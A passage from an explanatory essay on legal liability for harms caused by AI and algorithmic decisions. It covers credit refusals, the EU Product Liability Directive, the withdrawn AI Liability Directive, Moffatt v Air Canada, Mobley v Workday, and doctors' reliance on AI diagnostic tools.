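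The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) is more pessimistic. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that human oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate while shifting the blame to its operator. He would require an agency to show in advance that its form of oversight works. Lenders could do this by adding files with known errors to their reviewers' work and counting how many errors the reviewers catch.

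None of these experiments tested an appeal, in which the reviewer knows that someone has objected and why. If the refused applicant only asks for a human review, an employee may see the same missed payment in the same file and confirm the refusal in good faith. If she uses Article 15 to get her file and then sends a letter from the credit bureau confirming that the payment wasn't hers, the employee has evidence that the model didn't have.

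## Compensation when a decision cannot be reconstructed

The lender might reverse its refusal after reading the credit bureau's letter, but that wouldn't repay what the refusal had already cost the applicant. Suppose she needed the money at once, borrowed from a more expensive lender and paid €900 more in interest. To recover the €900, she would need a legal claim, and she might have to prove facts that nobody can find out any more.

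### What a claimant has to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. In a claim over a defective product, she has to prove a defect instead of a duty and a breach.

The applicant can prove her loss with two loan contracts. Duty is harder to prove, because courts in many countries hesitate to award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Breach and causation depend on records. If the lender kept her file and its model, it can run the corrected file through the model and show that the error caused the refusal. If it kept neither, she can't show that a correct file would have got her the loan.

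Some claimants have only statistics to support their case. An English claimant has to show that her version of events is more likely than not. Suppose a sound AI tool misses 5 of every 100 brain tumours and a faulty version misses 8. The fault accounts for three of the eight missed tumours, but nobody can tell which three. Each of the eight patients therefore has a 37.5% chance of having been harmed by the fault, and all eight would lose. If the faulty version missed 12, each patient's chance would be 7 in 12, or 58%, and all twelve might win. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that an English court has considered such a "doubling of the risk" test, but that judges remain reluctant to accept statistics in place of proof about the individual.

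### When the defendant lost the evidence

Courts have long had ways to help a claimant when the other side is responsible for missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Berz argues that English courts could draw similar inferences from missing AI records. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because there had been no duty to preserve it.

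A claim for compensation may therefore depend largely on whether the law requires a log. The EU's AI Act will make deployers of high-risk systems keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed that duty. Even once it applies, a patient who learns of a missed tumour two years later may find that the log has been deleted.

Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Berz thinks this will rarely work for AI, because even validated systems make some mistakes and several organisations may share control of them.

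### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives claimants more help by making manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It expressly covers software, and its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), treat AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

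The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court can make this easier:

1. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. It must take steps to protect trade secrets where necessary.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A product that lacks a legally required logging function breaks such a rule.
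3. If she has established a defect and her injury is of a kind that it typically causes, the court presumes causation.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also normally escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

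A patient whose tumour the tool missed would not have to explain how the tool works, but she would need some evidence of a defect. One missed tumour isn't enough, since sound tools miss some too. The manufacturer's test results might show that the tool performs badly on scans from her hospital's machine. If the court then found a defect, the third rule could help all eight patients in the example, although five of them would have fared no better with a sound tool. The manufacturer could use the same statistics to try to rebut the presumption.

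The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A tool that a hospital bought last year falls under the old rules unless an update or the system's continued learning changes it substantially. Some countries are late in passing the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with Member State transposition* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having passed theirs, while Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), national drafts differ on disclosure and on the defence for undiscoverable defects, so a patient's chance of compensation may depend on where she lives.

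### Why the directive doesn't help the applicant

The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant's €900 is pure economic loss. Her credit file also isn't a product, because the recitals exclude information from the definition. A worker dismissed because of a biased rating would have the same difficulty.

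The applicant has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which provides compensation for financial loss and distress. The CJEU has held that a claimant must show an infringement, damage and a causal link, but that the company is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. She could claim the €900 from the bureau that put the payment in her file, and perhaps from the lender. Her best evidence of causation would be the lender's explanation of the refusal, so she may need to obtain that explanation before she can win compensation.

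### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that courts could have ordered defendants to disclose technical documents even before a lawsuit, and presumed causation once the claimant had proved the other elements of the claim.

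These rules might have helped people whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, but the proposal left the definition of fault and the duty of care to national law, so the applicant would still have had to show that the lender owed her a duty. One recital also excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" when AI had only given advice, so the lender could have pointed to the employee who confirmed the refusal. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have rejected this argument by following the SCHUFA judgment, in which the court considered how strongly the decision-maker had relied on the score.

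The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary in May, and that the withdrawal became official in October. Technology companies had been pressing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI at a Paris summit just before the announcement, but Verfassungsblog says the proposal was already in trouble.

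Briefly's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. That criticism is fair, because the directive left so much to member states. But without it, claims based on fault depend even more on national law.

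### Treating the software's output as the organisation's own

A court doesn't always have to reconstruct what the software did. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

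In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

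The tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, because anyone could compare the answer with the policy. The same approach would work if a lender's chatbot misquoted an interest rate, but it works less well for a credit score, because there is no published correct score to compare it with. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

The American case *Mobley v Workday* was brought against a software supplier. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday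 had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates.

In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs were outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

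The next dispute is about records. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim for age discrimination, which Lin provisionally approved in May 2025. To belong, they must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked her in November 2026 to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members would have to sue individually, which few rejected job applicants could afford.

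Mills reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### A doctor who follows or rejects the AI

In medicine, a person usually makes the final decision, and courts have to judge how that person used the AI's advice. Suppose an English patient has had headaches for weeks, and her doctor uses an AI tool to read her brain scan. She has a tumour. In one version, the tool misses it and the doctor sends her home. In the other, the tool flags the tumour but the doctor dismisses the warning as a false alarm. Either way, her treatment starts a year late.

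Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor who followed the tool would probably not be negligent if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the NHS, had recommended it for such patients. Berz adds that the doctor could still be liable if she used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for patients like this one, or if it contradicted other evidence. For example, if the patient had also started having seizures, the doctor would have to investigate further despite a clear result from the tool.

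If the doctor acted reasonably, the patient can't recover damages from her or from the hospital as her employer. The patient might sue the hospital for choosing a bad tool, or the manufacturer for a defect. An EU patient could use the new presumptions against the manufacturer if the tool was recent enough.

A doctor who rejected the correct warning would not automatically be liable either. According to Berz, English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. A doctor may need to justify departing from one if the tool was lawfully in use, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and she could understand in clinical terms why it flagged the scan. She could justify her decision well with evidence that the tool performs poorly on similar patients, but not with unease alone.

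A warning that turns out to be correct may still have been unlikely to be correct when the doctor saw it. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, the test flags about nine of them and 89 healthy women, so a flagged woman has about a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor should not tell her that she probably has cancer, but should order another test.

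Froomkin and colleagues expect American courts to treat AI as the standard of care once it is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis. A doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will then find the decision very hard to defend. Doctors might therefore follow the machine even when they have good reason to doubt it.

Berz replies that a better average doesn't determine what is reasonable for a particular patient. Suppose doctors read 90% of scans correctly in every group. A tool reads 96% correctly for most patients but only 70% for a group that makes up 5% of patients. The tool is better overall, at 94.7%, but requiring doctors to follow it would triple the errors in the smaller group, from 10 to 30 per 100 scans. A doctor who knew this would be right to give the tool less weight for those patients.

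Berz and Froomkin and colleagues disagree partly about timing. Berz accepts that relying on AI may become part of ordinary competent practice, and that a doctor would then have to justify departing from it. Froomkin and colleagues are probably right that practice is moving that way, since AI already outperforms doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But Berz's conditions are a better rule for courts because they protect a doctor who can explain why the tool was unsuitable for a particular patient. They also give developers a reason to publish results for smaller groups of patients.

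### What each system pays

The main legal alternatives are liability for fault, strict liability, and a fund that pays without asking who was at fault.

| | Fault-based liability | Strict product liability | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | Duty, carelessness, causation and damage | A defect, causation and damage, sometimes with presumptions | An injury the fund covers and, usually, what caused it |
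| Who pays | The careless party or its insurer | The manufacturer or its insurer | The fund, which industry or taxpayers finance |
| What she receives if she succeeds | Usually full compensation, often after years | Full compensation for the kinds of harm covered | Usually a limited amount, but sooner |
| Patient whose careful doctor relied on a defective tool | Nothing from the doctor | Compensation from the manufacturer | Payment, if the fund covers missed diagnoses |
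| Refused loan applicant | Little prospect in negligence, but a possible GDPR claim | Nothing under the EU directive | Nothing, unless lawmakers set up a fund for such losses |

Berz suggests that lawmakers consider compensation funds for particular fields, or proportionate liability, where opacity makes it impractical to establish who caused a harm. Under proportionate liability, each claimant receives a share of her loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. If each of the eight patients with missed tumours lost £80,000, each would receive 37.5%, or £30,000. The manufacturer would pay £240,000, which equals the loss its fault caused, but the three patients it harmed would each receive less than half of what they lost. A fund could pay all eight in full, but it would then also have to compensate patients for tumours that sound tools miss.

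New Zealand has had a public no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974. Injured patients don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. They still have to show that treatment caused the injury, which could be difficult if an AI tool missed a disease and left no record. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes for defective products when there is no liable company or it is insolvent.

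### Payment without reasons

Strict liability and no-fault funds can compensate someone without explaining what happened, as can a settlement in a negligence claim. A manufacturer can lose a case because it failed to disclose evidence, and a fund may never investigate why a tool failed. This is why Kiener distinguishes answerability from strict liability.

There is a good case for accepting compensation without an explanation. If nobody can reconstruct a decision, insisting on one will delay payment or encourage someone to make up an explanation. A patient who can no longer work needs an income more urgently than she needs to know how an AI tool analysed her scan.

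Separating payment from blame might produce better explanations. *Liability's Blind Spot* proposes that healthcare adopt aviation's "just culture", in which investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame and staff can report mistakes without fear. A fund would compensate patients. But under the Montreal Convention, airlines are still strictly liable, up to a limit, for passengers' injuries in accidents on international flights. Strict liability can also encourage honesty, since a company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose by admitting a mistake.

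The argument against compensation is that it may leave the problem in place. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 people a year because of mismatched records, each loses €900 on average, and fixing the data would cost €500,000 a year. Compensating everyone would cost the lender only €180,000 a year, so it would save money by leaving the data alone. If only five people claimed, it would pay €4,500. Verfassungsblog also warns that opaque settlements can obscure who was responsible. Other victims then have less information to work with, and regulators may not notice a pattern.

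It seems reasonable to accept payment without reasons when the evidence is lost, but not when the organisation still has it. A fund could pay the patient first and then require the hospital and the manufacturer to hand over their records to an investigator, who would report the findings to her. New Zealand partly separates payment from investigation, since patients can take complaints about their care to a Health and Disability Commissioner. A €900 cheque with no explanation would be a poor settlement for the loan applicant if the other woman's missed payment stayed in her file, because the next lender would see it too.
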